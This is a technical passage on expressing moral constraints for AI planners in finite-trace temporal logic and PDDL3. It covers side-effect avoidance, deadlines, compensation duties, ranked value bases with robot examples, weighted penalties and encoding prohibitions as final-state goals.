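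Let φ → ψ abbreviate ¬φ ∨ ψ, "if φ then ψ". For each instance of C, the two requirements in LTLf are

C → GC  (dont-disturb)

C → FGC  (restore)

The C before the arrow refers to point 0. If C is false there, both formulas are true whatever the agent does. The formula does not include the exception for the goal, so the designer has to leave out any instance of restore that contradicts the goal.

Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that protects all of one user's files from other readers. If one file is already readable at the start, no plan can satisfy G *protected* for that file. The constraint dont-disturb(*protected*) only forbids the agent to expose more files. The same approach solves the blood-delivery robot's problem with *annoyed*, because ¬*annoyed* → G¬*annoyed* is true of every history that begins with someone already annoyed.

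Measuring from the initial state also prevents the constraints from contradicting each other. No plan can satisfy both Gp and G¬p, but a plan that never changes p satisfies both p → Gp and ¬p → G¬p. More generally, a plan that changes nothing satisfies every set of dont-disturb and restore constraints. A designer can therefore collect constraints from many people without checking them for consistency. Weld and Etzioni point out that this check is undecidable for ordinary constraints in first-order logic, meaning that no algorithm can always complete it.

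They give dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) as an example of a constraint that forbids the agent to change any instance of P, but by their own definition it forbids nothing, because no instance of a contradiction is true at the start. Preventing every change to P takes two constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)).

The drawback of this approach is that the reference state resets to the current state with each new command, so nothing that happened earlier counts against the agent. If the blood-delivery robot annoys someone on one trip, it starts the next trip with *annoyed* true and can use the horn freely. A drawer it left open on the first trip no longer counts as its mess on the second. Keeping one reference state for a whole day would solve this, but the robot would then also have to undo changes that people made during the day.

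### Refusing, evading and cleaning up

The constraints can still conflict with the goal. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. A program told to free disk space should therefore refuse if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it should go ahead if doing so means leaving one file uncompressed. Their ranking puts constraints that must hold throughout above those that must hold only at the end. Grandi and colleagues, however, rank subsistence, an end-state value, above property, so when a value must hold does not determine how important it is.

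The planner enforces dont-disturb while it is building the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would cause a breach. Suppose the constraint is that every file must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape. Deleting the file *paper.tex* then causes a breach exactly when there is no copy of it on tape. The planner has four possible responses to such a threat:

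- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner ignores the threat. This would apply if *paper.tex* did not exist at the start and the program had created it as a temporary file.
- **Confront.** If the action has the effect only in certain circumstances, the planner makes sure that they do not obtain. Deletion always removes the file, so this response is unavailable here. The blood-delivery robot could use it, since its horn is dangerous only near the operating theatre and it can drive away from there first.
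- **Evade.** The planner satisfies the constraint in another way, by copying *paper.tex* to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to free disk space.

If *paper.tex* exists at the start and has no backup, the planner must evade or refuse.

The rule for disavowing a threat is too permissive as Weld and Etzioni state it. Suppose the program copies *paper.tex* to tape, deletes the original and then wipes the tape, because its goal also requires a blank tape. The file was not on tape at the start, so the planner disavows the threat posed by wiping the tape, and both copies are lost. The planner should check whether the constraint was already violated at the start, rather than whether the effect was already true. Weld and Etzioni's procedure for restore does check this.

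That procedure has two phases. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions, adds a clean-up goal for each effect that violated a restore constraint, and extends the plan to achieve as many of these goals as it can. To print a compressed file, for example, the first phase produces a plan to uncompress and print it, and the second adds a step that compresses it again. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner also checks the actions it adds in the second phase.

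The method fails if the first phase achieves the goal in a way that makes a permanent mess when a cleaner way was available. For example, a robot might be able to reach the far side of a yard either by crossing wet cement or by going around it. Because the first phase ignores tidiness, it may send the robot across the cement, leaving tracks that no later action can remove. The planner could revise its first choice, but in the worst case it would have to search every way of achieving the goal.

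Weld and Etzioni report that this problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse. For serious irreversible damage, a designer can use dont-disturb instead. But dont-disturb would be too strict for minor irreversible damage, such as the tracks in the cement, if crossing the cement were the only way to reach the goal.

### Side effects

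dont-disturb and restore protect only what the designer thinks to list. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues reverse the default. Any change that the goal did not ask for is a side effect, and the planner looks for a plan with as few side effects as possible. They do not cite Weld and Etzioni, but the simplest version of their method amounts to placing a restore constraint on every fluent and its negation, then minimising the number of violations. Like restore, it compares only the first and last states. If Rob takes Adam's toy and puts it back, there are no side effects.

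Counting changed fluents treats a broken vase the same as a moved cup. Klassen and colleagues therefore also define side effects by how they affect other agents. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal from the initial state but cannot achieve it from the final state. It has a policy side effect if a particular way of reaching the goal would have worked before the plan but no longer does. A plan that only forces another agent to take a detour has a policy side effect but no goal side effect.

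In their main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck has to drive to a factory and can clean up at most three squares.

| What the planner minimises | Changed fluents | Animals' goals blocked (of 3) | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary plan cost | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
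| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimising changed fluents made the truck clean up some oil, but not where it would have helped the animals. In another test problem, the plan with the fewest changed fluents did harm by blocking a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The evidence for minimising blocked goals is thin, because the ordinary plan blocked none in seven of the twelve problems, leaving nothing to improve.

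Whether the beaver can reach the tree depends only on the current state, so a goal side effect violates C → FGC, where C is "the beaver can reach the tree". Writing C out in terms of oily squares could take a long formula, however. Like an end-state condition, the method checks what other agents can do once the plan is over, but not whether the truck gets in their way while it is driving. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (2025), by Tuisov and colleagues, instead addresses interference with a set of rules that restricts the agents' actions in advance so that they do not block each other's goals.

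All of these methods depend on fluents for the things that matter. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that side effects may become a bigger problem as planners use models learned from data. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about what the actions change. Someone who only gives a goal to a planner that uses a learned model may not know which fluents the model contains, and may expect the planner to understand without being told that it should not injure anybody. But a learned model may be detailed enough to include a fluent the person never thought of, such as one for whether a vase is broken.

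Even a complete physical model can miss some side effects. *Epistemic Side Effects*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, extends the idea of a side effect to changes in what people know. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may break nothing and still leave its owner unable to find the cups.

### The operators of PDDL3

Many requirements do not depend on the initial state. In *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2005) added a fixed set of temporal operators to the standard planning language for the fifth International Planning Competition. The table lists the main operators, each with an equivalent LTLf formula.

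| PDDL3 operator | LTLf | Moral example |
|---|---|---|
| at end φ | FGφ | When the plan ends, every child has a toy. |
| always φ | Gφ | An adult is in the room throughout. |
| sometime φ | Fφ | Adam gets to hold the rabbit. |
| sometime-after φ ψ | G(φ → Fψ) | If Beth is hurt, she gets treatment then or later. |
| sometime-before φ ψ | G¬φ ∨ (¬φ U (ψ ∧ ¬φ)) | Nobody operates on a patient who has not consented beforehand. |
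| at-most-once φ | ¬F(φ ∧ F(¬φ ∧ Fφ)) | No patient goes under anaesthetic a second time. |
| within t φ | φ ∨ Xφ ∨ … ∨ Xᵗφ | The blood arrives within t steps. |

Xᵗ means X repeated t times. In simple plans, "within" counts steps, and actions that happen together count as one step. In plans whose actions have durations, it refers to clock time.

A prohibition on a state has the form "always ¬φ". Even this simple case can make planning hard, because a partial plan can obey the prohibition yet lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached without violating it. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) built a planner that learns to recognise such states during its search. Their techniques often work better than only discarding states that violate the prohibition.

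PDDL3 constraints can refer only to fluents. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that referring to actions would also be useful, but they left this out. A PDDL3 version of property would therefore need an extra fluent that becomes true when someone takes a toy. Users also cannot nest PDDL3's operators freely, though some, such as "sometime-after", have a useful combination built in.

Two of their translations are incorrect on finite histories. They translate "at-most-once φ" as G(φ → (φ U G¬φ)), which requires φ to stop being true before the plan ends. If Adam gets a toy and keeps it, this formula is false, but their formal definition counts the constraint as satisfied because he has had the toy only once. The formula in the table agrees with the definition.

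The other problem concerns "hold-after t φ", which is supposed to mean that φ is true after time t. The encoding uses a dummy fluent d that is true from time t onwards and the constraint G(d → Fφ). If the plan continues past t, d is true in the last state, so φ must be true there, but the constraint doesn't require φ in any earlier state. A rule of quiet after ten o'clock would then permit noise all night as long as the last state was quiet. The correct constraint is G(d → φ).

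Gerevini and Long also let the user turn a constraint into a preference, which a plan may violate for a penalty. The position of the quantifier then matters, just as splitting property into narrower formulas does. A plan can violate the single preference "every tourist in the group visits Paris" at most once, but if each tourist has a separate preference, every tourist who misses Paris adds a violation.

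### Duties with deadlines

A deadline is easy to combine with a triggering event. PDDL3's "always-within t φ ψ" requires that whenever φ is true, ψ be true within t steps. It could express a duty to treat every injured person within ten steps of the injury. Other deadlines are events, such as supper or the end of a contract, and for these the type of duty also matters.

Guido Governatori and colleagues, who study how to check business processes against legal rules, distinguish achievement obligations from maintenance obligations. An achievement obligation requires something to be true at least once while the obligation is in force. A maintenance obligation requires it to be true at every point while the obligation is in force. Suppose Beth borrows Adam's book and promises to return it by supper and to keep it dry until then. Returning it is an achievement obligation and keeping it dry is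 a maintenance obligation:

G(*borrows* → (¬*supper* U *returned*))

G(*borrows* → (G *dry* ∨ (*dry* U *supper*)))

The formula for returning the book requires the book to be back at some point, with no supper before that point. Beth can return it at once or at the last minute. The formula for keeping it dry requires *dry* at every point before supper, or until the plan ends if there is no supper. Beth breaks the promise to keep the book dry as soon as it gets wet, but she can break the promise to return it only by letting the deadline pass.

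In these terms, an invariant prohibition is a maintenance obligation in force for the whole plan. An end-state condition is in force only at the last point, where "at least once" and "at every point" mean the same thing. FG and GF are equivalent on finite histories for the same reason.

Deadlines that fall after the end of the plan cause trouble. Suppose the plan covers only the afternoon. The formula for returning the book is violated unless Beth returns it before the plan ends, which moves her deadline forward by several hours. The alternative is

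G(*borrows* → (G¬*supper* ∨ (¬*supper* U *returned*)))

This formula expresses the real deadline, but it is also true if supper never comes during the plan, so the planner can satisfy it by stopping before supper with the book still in Beth's bag. A robot that makes one plan after another would need a fluent to record that the book is still due, so that the duty carries over to the next plan.

### Duties that arise after a breach

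Some duties apply only to someone who has already done wrong. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations, following a 1963 paper by Roderick Chisholm. A typical example is the duty to compensate a person one has harmed:

G(*harm* → F *compensate*)

This is an instance of PDDL3's "sometime-after". Combined with a prohibition on harm, it distinguishes between plans that the prohibition alone would rank equally.

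| Plan | G¬*harm* | G(*harm* → F *compensate*) |
|---|---|---|
| Rob harms nobody | satisfied | satisfied |
| Rob harms Adam and then compensates him | violated | satisfied |
| Rob harms Adam and does nothing about it | violated | violated |

Both formulas are necessary. With only the compensation formula, the planner would have no reason to prefer harming nobody to harming Adam and compensating him, so compensation would make the harm permissible. The prohibition alone would give the planner no reason to compensate Adam once the harm was done.

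A plan that harms nobody satisfies the compensation formula, because *harm* is never true. It satisfies G(*harm* → F *gloat*) for the same reason. Nothing in the logic marks compensation as the right response to harm and gloating as the wrong one. That distinction comes only from the designer's choice to include the first formula, and not the second, among the planner's values. Governatori uses cases like this in arguing that temporal logic cannot represent norms.

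The formula can also be too easy to satisfy. If Rob harms Adam three times and compensates him once at the end, the single payment satisfies it for all three harms. If *compensate* is a fluent that stays true once Rob has paid, it is worse still, because a payment made before the first harm covers every later one. A stricter version for harms and payments that are separate actions is

G(*harm* → X(¬*harm* U *compensate*))

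Rob must pay at some point after each harm, and he must do no further harm until he has paid. Two harms can therefore never share a payment.

In both versions, a plan that ends before Rob has paid violates the formula. This is the right result, because otherwise he could avoid the duty by ending his plan right after the harm.

### "Immediately after" and the last state

Ending the plan early is harder to deal with when a duty must be carried out in the very next step. Consider the rule "in cold weather, close the door immediately after opening it". Let *open* mean that the door is open. The door opens between two points if ¬*open* is true at the earlier point and *open* at the next. A direct translation of the rule is

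G((*cold* ∧ ¬*open* ∧ X *open*) → XX¬*open*)

In words, if it is cold and the door is closed now but open at the next point, it must be closed again at the point after that. This version uses the strong next, which is always false at the last point. Replacing XX¬*open* with X¬X *open* gives a version that uses the weak next for the final step.

| State of the door at each point | Strong next | Weak next |
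|---|---|---|
| closed, open, closed | satisfied | satisfied |
| closed, open, open | violated | violated |
| closed, open (the plan ends) | violated | satisfied |

The versions disagree only if the plan ends just after the door opens. Under the strong version, the robot has then broken the rule, even though it has had no chance to close the door. The strong version is equivalent to the weak one, which prohibits leaving the door open, plus a requirement that the plan not end just after the door opens.

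Separating them is usually better. With the weak next, the rule is a safety property, so a planner can discard any partial plan that violates it. With the strong next, the planner cannot do this, because opening the door violates the rule only until the door is closed. If the door must also be closed when the plan ends, the designer can add FG¬*open* as a separate value with its own rank. If the robot's task is to leave the door open for an ambulance crew, the designer can omit that value.

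The strong next can also condemn a robot that has done exactly what the designer wanted. Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Propositional Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, give a more lenient door rule, under which a door that opens at point i + 1 must be closed by point i + 3. They write it as

G((*closed* ∧ X¬*closed*) → XXX *closed*)

Suppose the robot opens the door, closes it in the next step and finishes its plan. The states are closed, open, closed, numbered 0 to 2. The formula is false because XXX *closed* needs a point 3. The formula also requires the door to be closed at exactly i + 3, so closing it early does not help if someone has reopened it by then. A translation of "by point i + 3" that also allows for the plan ending first is

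G((*closed* ∧ X¬*closed*) → XX(*closed* ∨ *last* ∨ X *closed*))

This is still violated if the plan ends at i + 1, as soon as the door is open. Changing XX to X¬X¬, which makes the second "next" weak, also allows that case.

Baier and McIlraith also show that two rules written with strong nexts can rule out the behavior they are meant to regulate. Suppose one rule requires that Beth have a turn immediately after each of Adam's turns, and another requires that Adam have a turn immediately after each of Beth's. On a finite history, both rules can hold only if neither child ever has a turn, because the last turn would have to be followed by another. With the weak next, the children can alternate until the plan ends.

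The weak next does not solve the problem if the rule refers to actions in the notation of Grandi and colleagues. There the cold-weather rule would be

G((*cold* ∧ do(Rob, *open*)) → X do(Rob, *close*))

If opening the door is Rob's final action, there is still a next point, the last one, and do(Rob, *close*) is always false there. The rule is therefore violated with either kind of "next". The designer has to mention the end of the plan by replacing X do(Rob, *close*) with X(do(Rob, *close*) ∨ *last*).

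A rule about regular meals needs the same repair. Suppose a designer requires at every point in the plan that the child get a meal within the next t steps, instead of requiring food only at the end. No steps remain after the last state, so the planner must serve a meal there even if the child has just eaten. Requiring *meal* ∨ *last* within t steps removes the need for that final meal and still forbids any longer gap between meals during the plan.

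## How are end-state values and prohibitions ranked when they conflict?

When Rob has only one toy to share between two children, no plan satisfies all the values. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict.

This conflict depends on the initial state and disappears if Rob starts with a second toy. In a physical conflict, by contrast, the available actions make the values incompatible in every initial state. For example, the blood-delivery robot can never get past a person in its way without annoying someone or being delayed. A new action, such as ringing a soft bell, might remove the conflict. A logical conflict, such as that between Gp and G¬p, remains whatever actions the robot has, so the designer has to change the values.

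### What to give up

A planner in a moral conflict has to set some values aside until a single plan can satisfy all the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining set a contraction. Every plan produces one, namely the set of values it satisfies, so a planner needs some way to tell which contractions give up as little as possible. They define two kinds of minimal contraction:

- A contraction is qualitatively minimal if the planner cannot add back any of the abandoned values.
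- It is quantitatively minimal if no other contraction keeps more values.

If one plan satisfies only value A and another satisfies only B and C, both may be qualitatively minimal, but only the second can be quantitatively minimal. Both definitions agree in the one-toy case.

| Rob's choice | Values kept | Values given up |
|---|---|---|
| Give the toy to Adam | Adam's subsistence, property | Beth's subsistence, equality |
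| Give the toy to Beth | Beth's subsistence, property | Adam's subsistence, equality |
| Keep the toy | property, equality | subsistence for both children |

Each choice keeps two values and cannot add back a third, so all three contractions are minimal in both senses. Grandi and colleagues imagine a robot that can obey either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both. Both definitions treat these two options as equally good, even though the first value matters far more.

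### The value base

They resolve conflicts by ranking the values, following the philosopher Isaac Levi's idea that some values serve only as tiebreakers. A value base is a list of sets of formulas, (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ), with the most important values in Ω₁. The planner compares two plans at rank 1 and moves to the next rank only if they tie. This comparison is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

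There are two versions, which differ in what counts as a tie. Under comparison by inclusion, two plans tie at a rank if they satisfy exactly the same values there. Plan π₂ is strictly better than π₁ if, for some rank k,

Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) ⊂ Sat(Ωₖ, π₂), and Sat(Ωⱼ, π₁) = Sat(Ωⱼ, π₂) for every j < k

Sat is again the set of satisfied values, and ⊂ means "is a proper subset of". Under comparison by number, the planner counts the satisfied values at each rank, so two plans tie if they satisfy equally many. A plan is non-dominated if no other plan is strictly better.

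In their 2023 paper, Grandi and colleagues apply this to Rob's single toy. Subsistence has rank 1, property rank 2 and equality rank 3. Giving the toy to Beth satisfies one of the two subsistence formulas, and keeping it satisfies neither, so Rob should give it away. When they swap the ranks of subsistence and equality, Rob should keep the toy, because the children's shares are equal only if both have nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down and often cite it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

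Giving the toy to Adam and giving it to Beth are incomparable under comparison by inclusion. At rank 1, each plan satisfies a subsistence formula that the other violates, so neither plan's set of satisfied formulas contains the other's. Under comparison by number, the plans are equally good. The difference seems harmless here, since Rob can choose either child under both methods.

Incomparability is not always harmless, because the planner does not compare incomparable plans at lower ranks. Suppose Adam has the only toy and only Rob can act. Rob can leave the toy with Adam or move it to Beth. The two plans are incomparable by inclusion at rank 1, so the planner never considers property. The theft is therefore non-dominated, even though it only changes which child has no toy. If the planner compares by number instead, the plans tie at rank 1 with one subsistence formula each. It then compares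 them on property and leaves the toy with Adam.

Counting gives the right answer here because the two subsistence formulas matter equally. It would suit a rank of very different values less well, since two satisfied values would always beat one. Grandi and colleagues say that incomparability can be useful in ethical dilemmas, and a planner could respond to it by asking a person. But a planner that picks any non-dominated plan could choose the one with the theft. If every rank contains only one value, the two versions order plans the same way and no plans are incomparable.

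### The blood-delivery robot

The blood-delivery robot's value base contains G¬*dangerous* at rank 1 and G¬*annoyed* at rank 2. The robot's two desires, to reach its destination and to do so without delay, are separate from the value base.

A number μ, the robot's degree of morality, determines where the desires go in the ranking. With m ranks of values, μ ranges from 1 to m + 1. The desires take rank μ, and any values at or below that rank move down one rank. A lower μ therefore makes the desires more important.

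The robot starts far from the operating theatre, with someone blocking its way. Before driving on, it can either sound the horn or ask the person to move.

| | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Fluents true after the first action | *delayed* | *annoyed* |
| Fluents true after the second action | *delayed*, *destination* | *annoyed*, *destination* |
| G¬*dangerous* | satisfied | satisfied |
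| G¬*annoyed* | satisfied | violated |
| F *destination* | satisfied | satisfied |
| F(*destination* ∧ ¬*delayed*) | violated | satisfied |

Near the theatre, the second plan violates G¬*dangerous* as well. The robot's choice then depends on μ and on where it is.

| μ | Order of importance | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safety, not annoying anyone, desires | ask | ask |
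| 2 | safety, desires, not annoying anyone | horn | ask |
| 1 | desires, safety, not annoying anyone | horn | horn |

With μ = 3, the plans tie on safety far from the theatre, and the robot asks because that plan is better at rank 2. Grandi and colleagues suggest lowering μ to 2 for an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation. The plans still tie on safety, but the planner now compares desires next, and the robot sounds its horn because that satisfies both desires while asking satisfies only one. Near the theatre, the planner chooses on safety before it reaches the desires, so the robot asks even if the delivery is urgent. With μ = 1 it would use the horn even there, so Grandi and colleagues restrict this robot to μ = 2 or 3.

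Desires rank lowest, but they still decide between plans that satisfy both values. Staying put and asking both satisfy the values, but only asking also delivers the blood, so with μ = 3 the robot asks.

The ranking also makes the choice easy to explain, because whenever one plan is better than another, a single rank decides between them. If a bystander asks why the robot used its horn, the answer is that both plans were safe, but only the one with the horn avoided a delay. The planner can quickly find the deciding rank for two given plans, though finding the best plan overall is much harder.

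In a shorter workshop version, Grandi and colleagues call the degree of morality possibly the most significant feature of their model. The name is somewhat misleading in this example, because getting blood to an operation is morally important in itself, and a robot that annoys somebody to get it there on time is not obviously less moral. Here μ mainly measures urgency, and someone still has to decide which deliveries are urgent enough to change it.

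### Adam's two toys

The robot's two values are both prohibitions. The toy-sharing world also has end-state values, and these can require Rob to break a prohibition. As an illustration, suppose that Adam has both toys, Beth has none and only Rob can act. Grandi and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their definitions settle it. These are Rob's main options:

| Rob's plan | Adam's toys / Beth's toys | Subsistence formulas satisfied | Property | Equality |
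|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 / 0 | 1 of 2 | satisfied | violated |
| Move one toy to Beth | 1 / 1 | 2 of 2 | violated | satisfied |
| Move both toys to Beth | 0 / 2 | 1 of 2 | violated | violated |
| Take both toys for himself | 0 / 0 | 0 of 2 | violated | satisfied |

In the published order, subsistence comes first. Moving one toy to Beth is the only way to satisfy both subsistence formulas, so Rob must take a toy from Adam. If property comes first, Rob must leave the toys alone. He has none of his own to give, so Beth ends up with nothing.

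There are six ways to rank the three values, and only the two that put property first forbid the theft. Equality also requires Rob to move a toy, so ranking property above subsistence does not forbid the theft if equality still ranks above property.

In all six orders, the formula for property begins with G and forbids taking a toy at any point in the plan, yet under four of the orders Rob should still take one. This is because G only determines when the planner checks for a breach. Whether another value can justify the breach depends on rank, so a prohibition is absolute in this framework only if its rank makes it so. An end-state value can be absolute in the same sense. When subsistence alone has the top rank, Rob should make sure that both children have a toy, whatever lower-ranked prohibitions he must breach to do so.

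Sharing the top rank does not make a prohibition absolute either. Suppose that property and the two subsistence formulas are all at rank 1, with equality at rank 2. Doing nothing satisfies property and Adam's subsistence, while moving one toy violates property but satisfies both subsistence formulas. The plans are incomparable if we compare the sets of satisfied formulas by inclusion, so both are non-dominated. If we count the formulas instead, the plans tie at two each, and equality breaks the tie in favour of moving the toy. A designer who wants property to be absolute has to give it the top rank alone or make it a hard constraint.

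### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) calls these strong constraints and says they can express legal requirements and operating procedures as well as physical goals. If property is a hard constraint, Rob leaves Adam's toys alone, as he does when property ranks above every other value.

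Hard constraints and a value base differ when no plan satisfies the requirement. If property and both subsistence formulas are hard constraints, the planner finds no acceptable plan for Adam's two toys. Rob may then do nothing by default, which leaves Beth without a toy even though nobody has decided that property matters more than subsistence. With a value base, the planner can always compare the remaining options.

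Top-ranked values and hard constraints also differ if a breach has already happened. A hard constraint such as G¬*annoyed* then rules out every plan, whereas a ranked planner treats all plans as tied on that value and uses the other values to choose between them.

The approaches can be combined. In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) let a designer add a hard constraint to a set of preferences. In their example, someone choosing dinner can rule out every plan that involves leaving the house, and the planner then uses the preferences to choose among the rest.

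### Penalties and weights

In PDDL3, each violated preference adds a penalty, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. Gerevini and Long considered a qualitative method but chose numerical penalties for this version of the language. In their example, the penalties for violating preferences p1, p2 and p3 are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates p2 and p3 is therefore better than one that violates p1 and p3, because its total is 6 rather than 11.

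Ranking the preferences in the order p1, p2, p3 would always give the same result as these penalties, because 10 is more than 5 + 1 and 5 is more than 1. The two methods can disagree when there are enough small penalties to add up to more than a larger one.

Suppose a hospital robot can take a dangerous route past an operating theatre or a safe route through a ward, where it will wake some patients. The penalty is 100 for taking the dangerous route and 1 for each patient it wakes.

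| Patients woken on the safe route | Total penalty, safe route | Total penalty, dangerous route | Choice by penalties | Choice with safety ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100 | safe | safe |
| 99 | 99 | 100 | safe | safe |
| 120 | 120 | 100 | dangerous | safe |

With 120 sleeping patients, the many small harms add up to more than the grave one. Raising the penalty for danger to 1,000 doesn't solve this, because the same problem occurs in a hospital with more than 1,000 patients on the route. If the harms are ranked rather than summed, the number of patients makes no difference.

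Weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver tries to assign true or false to variables so as to maximise the total weight of the satisfied clauses, raises the same issue. In the partial version, the solver must satisfy every clause marked as hard. Juma, Hsu and McIlraith (2011), in *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, translate planning tasks into this form. The initial state, the actions and the goal become hard clauses, and each preference becomes a soft clause with its PDDL3 penalty as its weight. The solver finds the best plan of a fixed length, but a longer plan can satisfy more preferences, so the planner may have to try several lengths.

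Grandi and colleagues rejected this approach because they wanted a guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never override safety. They also note that Juma and colleagues' preferences, which describe only the last state, cannot use LTLf.

Weights can provide the guarantee if the designer chooses them carefully. Juma and colleagues follow a convention for solvers that need a number even for hard clauses, and give each hard clause a weight greater than the sum of all the soft ones. Repeating this at every rank reproduces the comparison by number. If rank j contains nⱼ values, each value at rank k needs a weight of

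wₖ = 1 + Σ(j > k) nⱼwⱼ

The weights are set so that a violation at rank k outweighs all lower-ranked violations combined. In the toy-sharing world, equality has a weight of 1, property 2 and each subsistence formula 4. When Adam has both toys, doing nothing violates equality and Beth's subsistence, for a total of 5. Moving one toy violates only property, for a total of 2, so both the weights and the ranks favor Rob taking the toy.

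These weights grow quickly. With ten ranks of nine values each, a value at the top needs a weight of one billion. The designer also has to recalculate the higher weights whenever the lower ranks grow, which a value base doesn't require. For example, if the designer adds two values at the same rank as equality, each with a weight of 1, the weights in the bottom rank total 3 and can outweigh property.

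### Preferences with degrees

Bienvenu and colleagues offer a way to combine ranks with degrees of satisfaction. A preference in their language is a list of alternatives, each a temporal formula with a score. In their main examples, the scores run from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1 (not satisfied). The designer chooses how to combine the preferences. *lex* compares them in order of importance, *sum* adds up their scores, and *leximin* treats them as equally important and favours the plan with more of the best scores. For formulas that are either true or false, *leximin* counts how many the plan satisfies.

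In one example, Claire is tired and hungry. She has one preference about what she eats and another about how much trouble it takes to get the meal.

| Dinner | Food score | Trouble score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Spaghetti cooked after a trip to the shop | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Takeaway pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Crêpes cooked at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

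If food has top priority under *lex*, the dinners rank from best to worst in the order of the table. Both spaghetti dinners rank above the pizza, even the one that requires a shopping trip. Under *sum*, the pizza ranks first and the spaghetti dinner that requires a shopping trip ranks last.

Any two plans are comparable in this language, which Bienvenu and colleagues regard as an advantage. The language therefore cannot express Grandi and colleagues' comparison by inclusion. Grandi and colleagues say more generally that an earlier version of the language cannot model their value base efficiently. The 2011 version can model it efficiently for comparison by number. A designer can give each value a score of 0 if the plan satisfies it and a penalty otherwise, then use *sum* with the weights described above, scaled down to fit between 0 and 1.

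### Trivial gains and serious losses

Under strict ranks, a gain at a higher rank outweighs any loss at a lower one, however small the gain and however large the loss. This keeps many small values from together outweighing safety, but it is also the main objection to strict ranks.

Suppose the person blocking the blood-delivery robot is wearing headphones and doesn't hear the request to move. The robot can only wait or sound its horn. With μ = 3, it waits indefinitely, because not annoying anyone outranks delivering the blood. Lowering μ to 2 prevents the indefinite wait, but the robot would then sound its horn in a crowded corridor to avoid even a brief delay, however many people it annoyed. Neither setting captures the ordinary view that causing a little annoyance is justified to avoid a long delay but not a short one.

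Part of the problem is that *delayed* is either true or false, so a delay of one minute counts the same as a delay of an hour. Grandi and colleagues concede this weakness in handling matters of degree. Adding degrees would not solve the problem of strict ranks and could make it worse, because the planner considers a lower rank only after a tie, and finer scores make ties rarer. If safety were scored to three decimal places, a difference of 0.001 would settle the choice before the planner considered anything else. With true-or-false formulas, many plans tie on safety, so lower-ranked values can affect the choice.

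A more promising repair is to divide one value into several formulas of different severity and give them different ranks. The robot's values could be, in order:

1. It is never dangerous.
2. The blood arrives within ten minutes.
3. It never annoys anyone.
4. The blood arrives without delay.

If asking takes one minute and works, both plans satisfy the first two values, and the third favours asking. If the person can't hear the request, waiting violates the second value, so the robot sounds its horn. The degree of morality cannot produce this order by itself, because it moves all the desires to the same rank. The designer would have to add the ten-minute deadline to the value base as a separate value.

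The repair replaces a smooth trade-off with steps, so there is still a sharp change at ten minutes. The robot would annoy any number of people to arrive after nine minutes and fifty-nine seconds instead of ten minutes and one second. More deadlines would make each step smaller, but the designer would have to rank each one among all the other values. Weights handle such trade-offs more easily, but they require the designer to say how many annoyed people are as bad as a minute's delay.

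## Can a prohibition be rewritten as a condition on the final state?

Many planners accept only goals that must hold in the last state, whereas a prohibition such as G¬p covers every state. A designer can express the prohibition as a final-state goal by adding a fluent that records any breach and requiring that fluent to be false at the end.

### A fluent that records breaches

Call the new fluent *violated*. It follows three rules:

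1. At point 0, *violated* is true exactly when p is true.
2. Any action that makes p true also makes *violated* true, and nothing else does.
3. No action makes *violated* false.

G¬p is then true of a history exactly when *violated* is false in the last state, which in LTLf is FG¬*violated*.

To prove this, it is enough to show that *violated* is true at a point t exactly when p has been true at some point from 0 to t. At point 0 this is rule 1. Now suppose it holds at t, and consider t + 1:

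- If p was true at some point up to t, *violated* was already true at t, and by rule 3 it is still true at t + 1.
- If p becomes true for the first time at t + 1, the latest action made it true, so by rule 2 *violated* becomes true as well.
- If p has not been true at any point up to t + 1, *violated* was false at t and nothing has made it true since.

So the claim holds at every point, including the last point k. At k, *violated* is false exactly when p was false at every point from 0 to k, which is what G¬p requires.

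For a prohibition on an action, *violated* starts false and the forbidden action makes it true. In the toy-sharing world, any of the 48 forbidden combinations of an agent and a move would make it true. FG¬*violated* works where FG¬do(i, a) did not, because every action in the plan has taken effect by the last state. A plan in which Rob takes Adam's toy and puts it back now ends in a different state from one in which everyone skips, because *violated* is true only after the theft.

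The new fluent has the same all-or-nothing problem as the prohibition, because it can become true only once. A designer can add more fluents for "at least two thefts", "at least three thefts" and so on, and treat the absence of each as a separate value. Rob would then stop after taking one of Adam's four toys, because a second theft would violate one more value at the rank of property.

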